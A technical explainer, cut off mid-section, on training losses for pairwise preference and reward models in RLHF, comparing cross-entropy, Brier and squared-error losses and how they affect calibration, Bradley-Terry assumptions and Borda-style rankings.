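# Loss functions for pairwise preference models: cross-entropy, squared error and calibration

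## What a pairwise preference model predicts

A pairwise preference model takes a prompt and two candidate answers and returns the probability that people would prefer the first answer to the second. Most today are language models with extra training for this task. They are mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits a language model to preferences that are hard to write down as rules. In the usual process, described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), developers train a language model to follow requests, collect human comparisons, fit a preference model to them, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. Evaluators also use preference models as a cheap substitute for human voters when comparing chatbots.

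A pairwise preference model is trained on votes between two answers. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers chat with an assistant built by the AI company Anthropic. At each turn, the worker saw two answers and picked the more helpful and honest one or, in sessions meant to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one. Workers also marked how strong their preference was. The researchers discarded the comparisons with the weakest mark and treated the rest as plain choices of equal weight, with no ties. Each record of this kind holds a prompt x, two answers, and a label y that equals 1 if the voter chose the first answer and 0 if the voter chose the second.

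Annotators often disagree about which of two answers is better. Anthropic's researchers agreed with crowdworkers' choices only about 63% of the time. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines the prediction target as the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers a given answer. Below, q is that probability and p is the model's output.

Suppose ten annotators, who make up the whole population of interest, see answers A and B to the same prompt, and seven choose A. Then q is exactly 0.7. (If they were a sample from a larger population, 0.7 would be an estimate with a standard error of about 0.14.) A dataset that keeps one vote per pair will record a 1 for this pair with probability 0.7 and a 0 with probability 0.3, so the model has to infer the 0.7 from many similar cases.

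### The score gap and the sigmoid

The last layer of a neural network produces a number of any size, positive or negative, whereas a probability has to lie between 0 and 1. The sigmoid function converts the one into the other:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The input z is the score gap, which statisticians call the logit. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and positive gaps favour the first answer. A gap of 0.85 gives 0.70, a gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 4.6 gives 0.99. The inverse is z = ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. In the running example the odds are 7 to 3, so the gap is ln(7/3), or about 0.85. The curve flattens towards its ends, so raising the probability from 0.70 to 0.99 takes a gap more than five times as large, and no finite gap gives a probability of 1.

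### Separate scorers and joint readers

There are two common ways to produce the gap. A separate scorer processes each answer on its own, gives it a score r, and subtracts:

p = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Researchers usually call this a reward model. Lambert describes the standard construction, in which a small linear layer on top of a language model converts the model's internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word) into a single number.

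Subtracting the scores assumes the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The model gives every item a positive strength and sets the chance that A beats B to A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. Strengths of 7 and 3 give a chance of 7/10. If each strength is written as e^r, where r is the item's score, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by A's strength gives 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))), the sigmoid of the difference in scores. In the example, the scores are ln 7 ≈ 1.95 and ln 3 ≈ 1.10, and their difference is again 0.85.

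Scores of 101.95 and 101.10 would give the same prediction as 1.95 and 1.10, since only the difference enters the formula. A single score therefore means nothing. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged, so even unlimited data cannot determine which version of the scores training will produce.

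*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists other assumptions of the Bradley-Terry model, including that preferences are transitive and that annotators' individual habits play no part, and adds that real data often break these assumptions. To illustrate transitivity, suppose a third answer C loses to B with the same probability, 0.7. Score gaps add, so the model must score A 1.69 above C, which gives A a 0.84 probability of being preferred, whatever people think when they compare A and C directly. If most people preferred C to A, no set of scores could fit, because the gaps for A over B, B over C and C over A always sum to zero and so cannot all be positive. In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a Bradley-Terry scorer on data with such cycles and found that it did no better than random guessing. They chose the data to contain cycles, so the result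 demonstrates the model's limit but not how often it affects ordinary comparisons.

A joint reader avoids the assumption by taking both answers in one input:

p = σ(s(x, A, B))

Here s can be any function of the prompt and the two answers. The separate scorer is the special case in which s is a difference of two scores. Xu and colleagues join the prompt and both answers into one text and compute s from the network's state at the last token. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses a model that directly returns a number between 0 and 1. Evaluators can also use a general-purpose chatbot, which researchers call an LLM judge in this role. They ask it whether answer "A" or "B" is better and rescale the probabilities of those two tokens to sum to 1.

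Seeing both answers at once can help a model judge which is better. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes a judge that rated answers one at a time and used only about 20 distinct values, so many pairs tied. On 3,662 pairs where the ratings tied but the reference standard had a preference, direct comparison gave a verdict 97.9% of the time and reached 78.5% accuracy. Much of that gain comes from the coarse ratings, though, and a model trained to score answers separately rarely ties because its output is continuous.

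Ranking many answers takes more computation with a joint reader than with a separate scorer. For 16 answers to one prompt, a separate scorer needs 16 passes, while a joint reader needs 120 to compare every pair, or 240 if it reads each pair in both orders.

That last point matters because of swap symmetry, the requirement that the probabilities for the orders (A, B) and (B, A) add up to 1. A separate scorer has it automatically. Swapping the answers turns the gap z into −z, and

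σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) + e^(−z) / (1 + e^(−z)) = 1

In the example, the probability that A is preferred over B is 0.70, so the probability that B is preferred over A must be 0.30. A joint reader, however, computes its two outputs from different texts, and its formula doesn't require s(x, B, A) to equal −s(x, A, B), so the order of the answers can change the result.

### Loss, calibration and accuracy

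A loss measures how badly a prediction p fits an observed vote y. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss over the dataset. Where votes conflict, the choice of loss determines the value of p that training produces.

Absolute error, the plain distance between p and y, is an instructive failure. Seven votes of 1 and three of 0 give an average of

0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p = 0.7 − 0.4p

which keeps falling until p reaches 1. A model that minimises it will output certainty on a question where three people in ten disagree. A proper loss is one whose expected value is lowest when the model reports the true probability, here 0.7. Cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the observed vote, is proper, and Tang and colleagues rely on this when they identify its minimum with the true preference probability. The logarithm is doing real work. Lambert warns that maximising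 the average probability of the observed choices is a different objective from maximising the average log-probability, and the first of these is just absolute error turned upside down.

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If it gives 0.7 to a thousand pairs, the first answer should win about 700 of the votes. Calibration is a fairly weak property of a group of predictions. A model that matches q on every pair is always calibrated, but a calibrated model can be wrong about individual pairs. For example, if two pairs have true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, a model that outputs 0.7 for both is calibrated on these two pairs but wrong about each of them.

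Accuracy, meanwhile, counts only how often the favoured answer matches the vote. Four possible outputs for the running example show how little it registers:

| Score gap | Probability for A | Favoured answer | Votes matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.60 | 0.99 | A | 7 of 10 |
| 0.85 | 0.70 | A | 7 of 10 |
| 0.04 | 0.51 | A | 7 of 10 |
| −0.85 | 0.30 | B | 3 of 10 |

If seven of ten annotators prefer the first response in a pair, a model can match at most seven of their ten labels. Outputs of 0.99, 0.70 and 0.51 all match seven, because each favors the first response. But 0.99 implies that one annotator in a hundred would disagree, when the actual rate is thirty in a hundred.

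Measured data show the same separation between accuracy and calibration. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, as a judge on human-labelled pairs from the benchmark MT-Bench. The model picked the answer people preferred 73.1% of the time. Its expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and observed accuracy) was 0.239 when confidence was taken from the token probabilities and 0.146 when the model was asked to write its confidence as a number. The verdicts, and therefore the accuracy, were identical in both cases. Despite their lower calibration error, the written numbers were not useful for spotting mistakes. They scored 0.497 on a measure of how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance, while the token probabilities scored 0.658.

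### Why the probability matters as well as the ranking

A developer who wants only the best of several answers can take the top-ranked one and ignore the size of the score gaps, but reinforcement learning depends on that size. In this stage of training, the language model writes answers, the preference model's scores serve as rewards, and an algorithm makes high-reward answers more likely. Xu and colleagues show that in one common algorithm, each answer's weight in the update is its average score gap over the other answers to the same prompt. In the running example, where the correct output for A is 0.70, an output of 0.99 therefore pushes the language model towards A 5.4 times as hard as it should.

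Inflating every gap by the same factor would be a mild problem. RLHF normally includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and a developer could restore the balance by raising that penalty in proportion. Uneven inflation is worse, because the prompts with overstated gaps dominate the update and no single change to the penalty corrects this.

Calibrated scores also give the reward a meaning outside training. A gain of one unit means that people prefer the new answer to the old one about 73% of the time, which equals a gain of roughly 174 points on the Elo scale used in chess. Bai and colleagues found their preference models very well calibrated when trained on helpfulness data alone, and slightly underconfident when trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data. They trusted the conversion only within the range of scores they had checked, and saw serious failures once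 training pushed scores far above that range.

Calibrated probabilities are also useful for estimating win rates. Suppose 70% of people prefer the first of two chatbots' answers on each of 100 prompts. Counting the favoured answer on each prompt gives the first chatbot a 100% win rate, while averaging calibrated probabilities gives 70%, which matches the human figure. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that language models are ranked more accurately using the probabilities than using counted wins.

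Averaging helps only if the probabilities match people's preferences. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that when a judge gives only verdicts, the share of wins it awards a system estimates how often the judge prefers that system, rather than how often people do. If people prefer one system on 70% of prompts, and the judge agrees with them 80% of the time whichever system they prefer, the judge's win rate for that system is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62%. The errors can be much larger. Li and colleagues had several versions of a judge estimate how often Google's Gemma 1.0 model beats its successor, Gemma 1.1, over 900 prompts. Human voters preferred Gemma 1.0 43% of the time, while the judges' estimates ranged from 31% to 74%. The versions trained to match preference probabilities came closer to the human figure. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*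 (2026) uses a simpler method, fitting a single multiplier to each judge's score gaps before the sigmoid, using human votes. For seven of eight judges, the remaining calibration error was between 0.027 and 0.058. The resulting probabilities were then used to compute Elo ratings.

Finally, a probability lets a developer accept the clear cases and send the doubtful ones to people. Badshah and colleagues use a sample with human labels to set the cut-off, so that the expected error rate among accepted verdicts stays below a chosen limit if new cases resemble the sample. With a limit of 10%, the observed rate was between 9.7% and 9.9%. A fixed cut-off is less reliable when the model is overconfident. At 0.99, the running example would pass almost any cut-off, and the developer would not see that three in ten annotators disagreed.

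A probability near one half can mislead about which pairs would benefit from a stronger judge. Xu and colleagues send difficult pairs to a stronger LLM judge, but they select them by a separate measure of how far a pair lies from the training data. They reason that a better judge cannot remove disagreement among annotators, but may be able to supply knowledge the model lacks about an unfamiliar pair.

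## Cross-entropy and the probabilities it produces

Most preference models use cross-entropy as their training loss. It comes from maximum likelihood, a method that chooses the model under which the recorded data are most probable.

### Deriving the loss

A model that outputs p assigns probability p to a vote for the first answer and 1 − p to a vote for the second. Since y is 1 in one case and 0 in the other, a single expression covers both:

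p^y × (1 − p)^(1 − y)

If the votes are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these terms. Products of thousands of small numbers are awkward to work with, so statisticians maximise the logarithm instead, which peaks in the same place and turns the product into a sum. Reversing the sign gives a quantity to minimise. For one vote it is

L = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

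One of the two terms is always zero. At p = 0.7, the loss is −ln 0.7, or 0.36, for a vote for the first answer and −ln 0.3, or 1.20, for a vote for the second. In a separate scorer, the loss becomes −ln σ(r_w − r_l), where r_w is the winning answer's score and r_l is the losing answer's. Lambert shows that this equals ln(1 + e^(r_l − r_w)), the form some papers use.

Now suppose that a share q of annotators prefers the first answer. Averaging the loss over their votes puts q where y stood:

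L(p) = −[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)]

Its derivative with respect to p is

dL/dp = −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p) = (p − q) / (p(1 − p))

The denominator is positive, so the loss falls when p is below q and rises when p is above q. Its only minimum is at p = q, which makes cross-entropy a proper loss.

Training changes the score gap z, however, and p changes only as a result. The slope of the sigmoid is dp/dz = p(1 − p), which cancels the denominator and leaves

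dL/dz = p − q

The gradient is the prediction minus the target. In the running example, with q = 0.7, three predictions give the following values:

| Prediction p | Score gap | Average loss | Gradient p − q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.693 | −0.20 |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.611 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1.389 | +0.29 |

Training moves the gap in the opposite direction to the gradient, so it raises the gap when the predicted probability is 0.50 and lowers it when the probability is 0.99. The overconfident prediction of 0.99 has twice the loss of a prediction of 0.50, even though it correctly ranks A above B. Nearly all of that loss comes from the three annotators in ten who chose B, since each of their votes has a loss of −ln 0.01, or about 4.6.

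At p = 0.7, the gradients from the individual votes cancel. Each of the seven votes for A contributes a gradient of size 0.3 toward a larger score gap, and each of the three votes for B contributes one of size 0.7 toward a smaller gap, so the total is 2.1 in each direction.

Even a perfect model has a loss of 0.611 here, because the annotators disagree. A validation loss of about 0.6 can therefore come from a weak model or from a good model on contested questions, and a developer can't tell which from the loss alone.

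### How a proper loss can produce overconfident models

The votes can cancel only if the data include the dissenting ones. Most preference datasets hold one vote per pair, so the target for each pair is 1 or 0. If the recorded vote is 1, the gradient is p − 1, which is negative at every finite score gap, so training can always lower the loss by widening the gap. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) states the general rule that, for a single pair with q strictly between 0 and 1, the loss has one minimum, at the log-odds of q. If every label agrees, q is 0 or 1 and the loss has no finite minimum.

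The next table shows one pair with a recorded vote for A as training widens its gap. The last column gives the expected loss on a new vote, given that 70% of annotators prefer A.

| Score gap | Prediction p | Loss on the recorded vote | Expected loss on a new vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.39 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 3.00 |

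With each row, the training loss falls and the loss on new votes rises. Accuracy stays the same, so a developer who monitors only accuracy would miss the problem. For pairs like this one, the single recorded vote is for B, the less popular answer, three times in ten. A model that memorises those votes becomes equally certain of B.

Real networks compute the gaps for all pairs with the same parameters, rather than adjusting a separate gap for each pair. If a network can't distinguish two similar pairs, it must give them similar predictions. Opposite votes on the two pairs then push those predictions in opposite directions, much as conflicting votes on one pair would. Overconfidence should therefore grow as the network gets better at recognising individual training examples, which is more likely with a large network or repeated passes over the data.

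Preference datasets typically contain too few comparisons to estimate a separate score for each answer from the results alone. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts them with a public chatbot arena, where 130 models met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 per model. A typical preference dataset compares each answer only once, so N answers give N/2 comparisons, while estimating N separate scores from results alone takes at least on the order of N log N. The preference model therefore has to infer scores from patterns in the text that carry over from one answer to another.

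*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) illustrates the danger of minimising cross-entropy when a pair has few comparisons. In its example, three answers have true scores of 1, 0 and 0. The dataset contains 1,000 comparisons of the first answer with the second, but only one of the first with the third. The first answer should beat the third 73% of the time, but with only one comparison, minimising cross-entropy sends the first answer's score minus the third's to plus or minus infinity. There is a 27% chance that the third answer wins that comparison and the difference goes to minus infinity, in which case a language model trained on these scores would learn to give the third answer.

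They saw a milder version of this in neural networks. They labelled Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they treated as the truth, and then trained smaller scorers of 125 million to 3 billion parameters on the labels. With ordinary cross-entropy, the loss on test data began to rise after one or two passes through the dataset. It kept falling when they gradually replaced the labels with each scorer's own predictions.

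Lambert reports that most developers take a simpler precaution and train for a single epoch. To explain why stopping early helps, Zhu and colleagues show that when all scores start equal, a single gradient step moves each answer's score in proportion to its wins minus its losses. In their example, the first answer has a surplus of about 460 wins, and the third has a surplus or deficit of one, depending on the lone vote. The first answer therefore leads either way, although the size of its lead is a poor guide to the true probability.

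Overconfidence is not inevitable, since Anthropic's helpfulness models, described in the previous section, learned from single votes and were still well calibrated. But large score gaps are hard to estimate even without memorisation, because the sigmoid is very flat near its ends. Raising a prediction from 0.70 to 0.705 adds 0.02 to the score gap, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.995 adds 0.70. Sun and colleagues conclude from the same property that annotators should compare answers of fairly similar quality.

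### What the Bradley-Terry form adds

The derivation above lets the gap for each pair take any value. A model that scores each item separately can't set each gap independently, because all its gaps are differences between the same scores. Minimizing cross-entropy then gives the best fit across all the pairs together, and the predicted probability for a given pair need not equal q.

A cycle shows the restriction at its most severe. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.7, and that the dataset compares all three pairs equally often. Call the scores a, b and c. The gradient for A's score adds up p − q over the two comparisons that involve A:

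(σ(a − b) − 0.7) + (σ(a − c) − 0.3)

If the three scores are equal, both sigmoids are 0.5 and the sum is −0.2 + 0.2 = 0. The sums for B and C are also 0. The loss is convex (bowl-shaped) in the scores, so a point where every gradient is zero is a minimum. The fitted model therefore gives 0.5 for every pair.

Moving away from equal scores increases the total loss. For example, raising A's score by 0.5 lowers the loss on A against B from 0.69 to 0.62 but raises the loss on A against C from 0.69 to 0.82. More data would not help, because the calculation already uses the exact probabilities.

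This model is calibrated even though it is useless. If the answers in each pair appear in random order, the first answer wins half the time, as the model predicts.

A model that reads both items together can assign a separate gap to each pair. If it sets all three gaps to 0.85, it predicts 0.7 for A over B, B over C and C over A, which lowers the average loss from 0.693 to 0.611. The model's form allows this, but whether a particular network learns it depends on its data and training.

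In the tests on cyclic data by Zhang and colleagues, the separate scorer's accuracy was 50.0% on one dataset and between 61.6% and 62.9% on three others. A scorer can reach 67% without representing the cycle, because three of the six possible rankings of three answers get two of the three comparisons in a cycle right. The higher figures therefore don't mean that the scorer had partly learned the cycles. A model that described each answer with several numbers instead of one score reached 100% on all four datasets.

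### The ranking that cross-entropy produces

The same compromise can change the ranking even when the majority preferences are consistent and contain no cycles. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) work out which ranking the loss produces. They assume unlimited data and let each answer to a prompt have any score, so neither noise nor a network's limits affect the result.

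Their proof uses the gradient for one answer's score, which is the average of p − q over the opponents that answer meets. This gradient is zero at the minimum, so each answer's average predicted chance of winning equals its actual average win rate. (Ernst Zermelo found this identity before Bradley and Terry rediscovered it.) Because a higher score raises an answer's predicted chance against every opponent, the answer with the higher average win rate must have the higher score.

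This is the ranking of the Borda count, a voting rule named after the 18th-century French scholar Jean-Charles de Borda. It orders candidates by how often voters prefer them to a randomly chosen rival, which can differ from the order that majorities would give. Suppose that 55% of annotators prefer A to B, 55% prefer A to C, and 90% prefer B to C. If the dataset compares the three pairs equally often, cross-entropy gives these predictions:

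| Comparison | Actual share | Bradley-Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| A over C | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| B over C | 0.90 | 0.76 |

The model ranks B first, even though A beats both B and C in a majority vote, because B wins 67.5% of its comparisons on average and A wins 55%. B's average is higher because it does so well against C. The predicted averages match the real ones exactly, but the prediction for every pair is wrong by 14 percentage points. If the dataset held only the comparison between A and B, the same loss would give A a 0.55 probability of winning and rank it first.

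An and colleagues draw the same distinction, citing earlier work showing that cross-entropy recovers the majority's choice for a fixed pair but produces a Borda-like ranking over many pairs. They also simulated preferences over five to nine alternatives, giving each alternative its own free score so that only the loss could affect the outcome. When preferences formed cycles or near-ties, the standard cross-entropy loss failed to pick the alternative that won the most head-to-head contests. In a simulation with several groups of voters, it often passed over an alternative that beat every other by majority vote. The preferences were artificial and chosen to separate the voting rules, so the results don't show how often the rules disagree on real data.

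The losses that An and colleagues propose instead of cross-entropy follow majorities more closely, but they don't produce calibrated probabilities. One of them, based on the Kemeny voting rule, equals one minus the probability given to the observed vote. This is the absolute error from the previous section, which pushes a prediction of 0.7 towards 1. Another loss would also make the gaps grow without limit if there were no added penalty on their size, so the strength of the penalty partly determines the final gap.

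Whether a Borda ranking is a defect depends on what the developer wants. Halpern and colleagues note that it favours broadly acceptable answers over ones that divide people, which may suit a public assistant but can also reward blandness. Less attractively, the ranking depends on which answers happen to be in the dataset. In the example above, A would come first if C made up less than one-eighth of the answers drawn for comparison. Language models often produce many near-copies of one answer, so chance in sampling could decide which answer the preference model ranks highest.

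Borda's rule also concerns only the order of the scores, and their values can mislead in a different way. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied a language model that predicts what happens when a robot arm pushes a cube. The model assigns probabilities to 12 possible outcomes, and the researchers could check those probabilities against 80 simulated variations of each push. Before the experiment, the model's estimates of the chance of a dangerous outcome were off by only 2.4 percentage points on unfamiliar layouts.

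They then trained the model further on comparisons. A simulated judge chose whichever of two candidate outcomes was closer to what had happened, and the training treated each outcome's probability as its Bradley-Terry strength. This moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that never occurred in any of the 80 variations, because an outcome can win comparisons by resembling what usually happens, even if it never happens itself. The model ended up where the researchers had predicted by calculating the minimum of the loss, so more comparisons would not have fixed the problem. With the same comparisons, a loss that accounted for the judge's rule misplaced at most 1.4 points.

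The order of the outcomes differed from the Borda count in 107 of 153 conditions. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem counts a tie as half a win and the loss in this experiment ignored ties. The study covers one small model and one simulated task, but it gives a reason not to read a score trained on comparisons as the probability of anything other than winning a comparison.

### Whether a correct ranking is enough

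Sun and colleagues argue that most developers don't need accurate preference probabilities, because the purpose of a reward model is to identify good answers. For that, it only has to put answers in the right order, a property they call order consistency. If r is the true score and r̂ the learned one, then r̂(A) − r̂(B) must have the same sign as r(A) − r(B) for any two answers A and B. Stretching or squeezing the scores changes the probabilities but not the order.

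A developer could therefore use any method that ranks well. One alternative that has been tested splits each pair and labels one answer a winner and the other a loser. An ordinary classifier learns to predict these labels, and its output before the sigmoid serves as the score. The score estimates how likely an answer is to win against a typical opponent. The difference between two such scores is not guaranteed to give the probability for that particular pair.

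They compared the methods in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models and two Anthropic datasets. Larger reward models stood in for human annotators, with error rates from 5% to 38%. Each trained scorer picked the best of 500 answers, and the larger reward model graded its choice. The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley-Terry scorers, except when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, and their performance fell less as the labels became noisier. Human preference data are probably among the noisier cases, given how often annotators disagree. But picking the best of 500 answers tests only the ranking, so the experiment cannot show which method gives better probabilities.

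The argument is sound for that kind of selection but weaker for reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. According to Halpern and colleagues, the ideal result of such training makes the new probability of an answer proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is its score and β sets how strongly training follows the scores. If three answers start out equally likely and β is 1, scores of 0, 1 and 2 give the highest-scoring answer a 67% share of the new model's output. Scores of 0, 1 and 10 rank the answers in the same order but raise that share to 99.98%.

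Fixed cut-offs depend on the values too. In the robot experiment, a developer might allow a push only if the predicted chance of a dangerous outcome is below some limit. Shi and colleagues set the limit using the accurate model and kept it after the Bradley-Terry training. The inflated danger estimates made the system reject safe pushes, which lowered utility by 3.2 points per decision on the conditions used in training, where a successful push is worth 100. Choosing a new limit reversed this reduction, but that required the true outcome frequencies, which the comparisons were meant to replace. The reduction averaged less than one point once the researchers removed four physically impossible outcomes from the list.

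*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends a separate calibration step to convert scores into probabilities for uses such as safety filters or deciding which model should handle a request. This step needs its own labelled data. It also cannot restore distinctions that the scores have lost. In the three-answer cycle, every gap is zero, so no function of the gap can assign 0.7 to some comparisons and 0.3 to others.

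Sun and colleagues accept that calibrated probabilities are harder to achieve than a correct ranking, and they call cross-entropy "almost necessary" for getting them. The word "almost" is needed because other proper losses, including squared error on the probability, are also minimized at p = q.

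## Three losses called squared error

Papers on preference learning use the name "squared error", or mean squared error (MSE), for three different losses. They square the distance to a target in each case, but the distances concern a probability, a score gap or a rating. The difference matters for anyone who wants probabilities, as the running example with q = 0.7 illustrates:

| Loss | What it compares | Result when 70% prefer A |
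|---|---|---|
| Brier loss | Predicted probability with a vote of 1 or 0 | Probability of 0.70 |
| Squared error on the score gap | Score gap with a vote of +1 or −1 | Gap of 0.4, which the sigmoid turns into 0.60 |
| Rating regression | Score of one answer with its rating | Two predicted ratings and no probability |

### Squared error on the probability

The Brier loss takes its name from the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. For one vote it is (p − y)². If a share q of annotators prefers the first answer, the average over their votes is

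q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on p, so the minimum lies at p = q and the loss is proper, like cross-entropy. In the running example, the average loss cannot fall below 0.21, because the annotators disagree.

The two losses differ in how they get to that minimum. Differentiating (p − q)² with respect to p gives 2(p − q), and multiplying by the slope of the sigmoid, p(1 − p), gives the gradient for the score gap:

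dL/dz = 2(p − q)p(1 − p)

With cross-entropy, the factor p(1 − p) cancels and leaves p − q. Here it stays, and it approaches zero as the prediction approaches 0 or 1. The following gradients are for a vote for the first answer, so the target is 1:

| Prediction p | Score gap | Cross-entropy gradient | Brier gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.60 | −0.99 | −0.02 |
| 0.10 | −2.20 | −0.90 | −0.16 |
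| 0.33 | −0.69 | −0.67 | −0.30 |
| 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | −0.30 | −0.13 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | −0.01 | −0.0002 |

When the model outputs 0.01 and the vote is 1, the cross-entropy gradient is about 50 times as large as the Brier gradient. The Brier gradient is largest at p = 1/3, and below that point it shrinks as the prediction gets worse.

This is useful if the vote is a mistake. Suppose the model correctly gives the first answer a 1% chance of being preferred, but an annotator votes for it by clicking the wrong button. Under cross-entropy, this pair affects the network's shared parameters about twice as strongly as a pair on which the model is undecided (a gradient of 0.99 against 0.50). Under the Brier loss, its effect is about one-thirteenth of an undecided pair's (0.02 against 0.25). These ratios matter more than the absolute sizes because common optimisers such as Adam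 rescale the gradients, which cancels any factor that applies to every pair.

The protection covers isolated mistakes that the model already confidently contradicts, but it doesn't correct for a steady error rate. If 95% of annotators prefer A on a group of pairs that the network cannot tell apart, and one vote in ten is recorded backwards, A gets 86% of the recorded votes. Both losses then have their minimum at 0.86.

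The same weak gradient slows learning when the vote is right and the model is wrong. If a single pair's gap changes by 0.1 times the gradient at each update, moving the prediction from 0.01 to 0.50 takes about 56 updates with cross-entropy and about 580 with the Brier loss. Starting from 0.0001, it takes about 100 updates with cross-entropy and about 50,000 with the Brier loss. A new preference model usually starts with gaps near zero, where the Brier gradient is half the size of the cross-entropy gradient and training proceeds normally. The risk is greater when a developer retrains a model that is already confident, for example on a new kind of prompt where its old judgements are wrong.

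The Brier loss does not prevent the overconfidence that comes from memorising single votes, either. The gap for a pair with a single recorded vote still grows without limit, but more slowly than with cross-entropy. After 10,000 of the updates described above, starting from a gap of zero, the prediction is 0.999 with cross-entropy and 0.98 with the Brier loss. Both are far too high if 70% of annotators prefer A.

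Two proper losses can also lead to different predictions when the model cannot output q for every pair. In the previous section's example, where the Borda ranking went against a majority, cross-entropy gave a Bradley-Terry model probabilities of 0.41 for A over B, 0.69 for A over C and 0.76 for B over C. The Brier loss gives 0.43, 0.69 and 0.74. B still ranks first, but its average predicted chance of winning is 66%, while it actually wins 67.5% of its comparisons. The match between predicted and actual averages, which the proof of the Borda ranking relies on, is therefore specific to cross-entropy.

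### Log loss and Brier loss when learning is costly

A network has limited data, capacity and training time, so it will not learn every distinction between pairs. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, compares how strongly log loss (another name for cross-entropy) and the Brier loss reward learning these distinctions. The comparison is one application in a paper of economic theory, whose main subject is whether developers should build a user's priorities into the training loss or apply them to the predictions afterwards.

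In the earlier example, a model outputs 0.7 for two pairs whose true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.5. Learning to separate them lowers the average cross-entropy from 0.611 to 0.509, a gain of 0.102, and the average Brier loss from 0.21 to 0.17, a gain of 0.04. If learning the distinction requires the equivalent of 0.07 in regularisation or training effort, it is worthwhile under cross-entropy but not under the Brier loss. The difference is larger near certainty, where separating a 0.99 pair from a 0.97 pair gains about 27 times as much under cross-entropy as under the Brier loss.

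The general argument uses the lowest expected loss a model can reach at each q. For cross-entropy this is the entropy, −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q), and for the Brier loss it is q(1 − q). Both curves are concave, and a more sharply curved one means a larger gain from telling pairs apart. The second derivatives are −1/(q(1 − q)) and −2. Since 1/(q(1 − q)) is never below 4, the cross-entropy curve bends more sharply everywhere. Gans concludes that cross-entropy produces predictions at least as informative as those from the Brier loss, and that anyone who uses them to maximise expected utility does at least as well in any decision.

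This result holds only if the scale of the losses and the resources needed for learning stay fixed. Multiplying a loss by a constant greater than 1 leaves its minimum at p = q but makes every distinction more valuable relative to the resources needed to learn it. If the Brier loss is multiplied by k, its second derivative becomes −2k, and the ordering holds for all q only while 2k is at most 4, or k is at most 2. In the example with 0.9 and 0.5, the scaled Brier loss offers the larger gain once k exceeds about 2.5. The common version of the Brier score that adds up the squared errors for both outcomes has k = 2, which is exactly the limit.

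Developers rarely hold this scale fixed on purpose. Changing the loss while keeping the same weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) changes the balance between them, and a new learning rate or stopping time may change it too. The proof also assumes that one loss's predictions are a blurred version of the other's, which makes the two comparable, and that the predictions are calibrated to begin with. It therefore doesn't cover overconfidence from memorising votes.

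Gans offers a way to check the theory on real models. After calibrating both models, a researcher can choose a series of cut-offs and average the amount by which the predictions exceed each one, counting predictions below the cut-off as zero. If the theory holds, this average is at least as high for the log-loss model at every cut-off. If the two models' curves of these averages cross repeatedly, the theory does not describe that case.

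### Squared error on the score gap

A developer can also skip the sigmoid during training and compare the score gap z directly with a target t, using the loss (z − t)². Zhang and colleagues train their preference model with cross-entropy but give this loss as an alternative for data with continuous scores. They require the target to be the true score gap, which is 0.85 in the running example.

Such targets are hard to get. A single vote corresponds to a probability of 1 or 0, which implies an infinite score gap. Another preference model could supply finite gaps, but a model trained on them would inherit the first model's errors.

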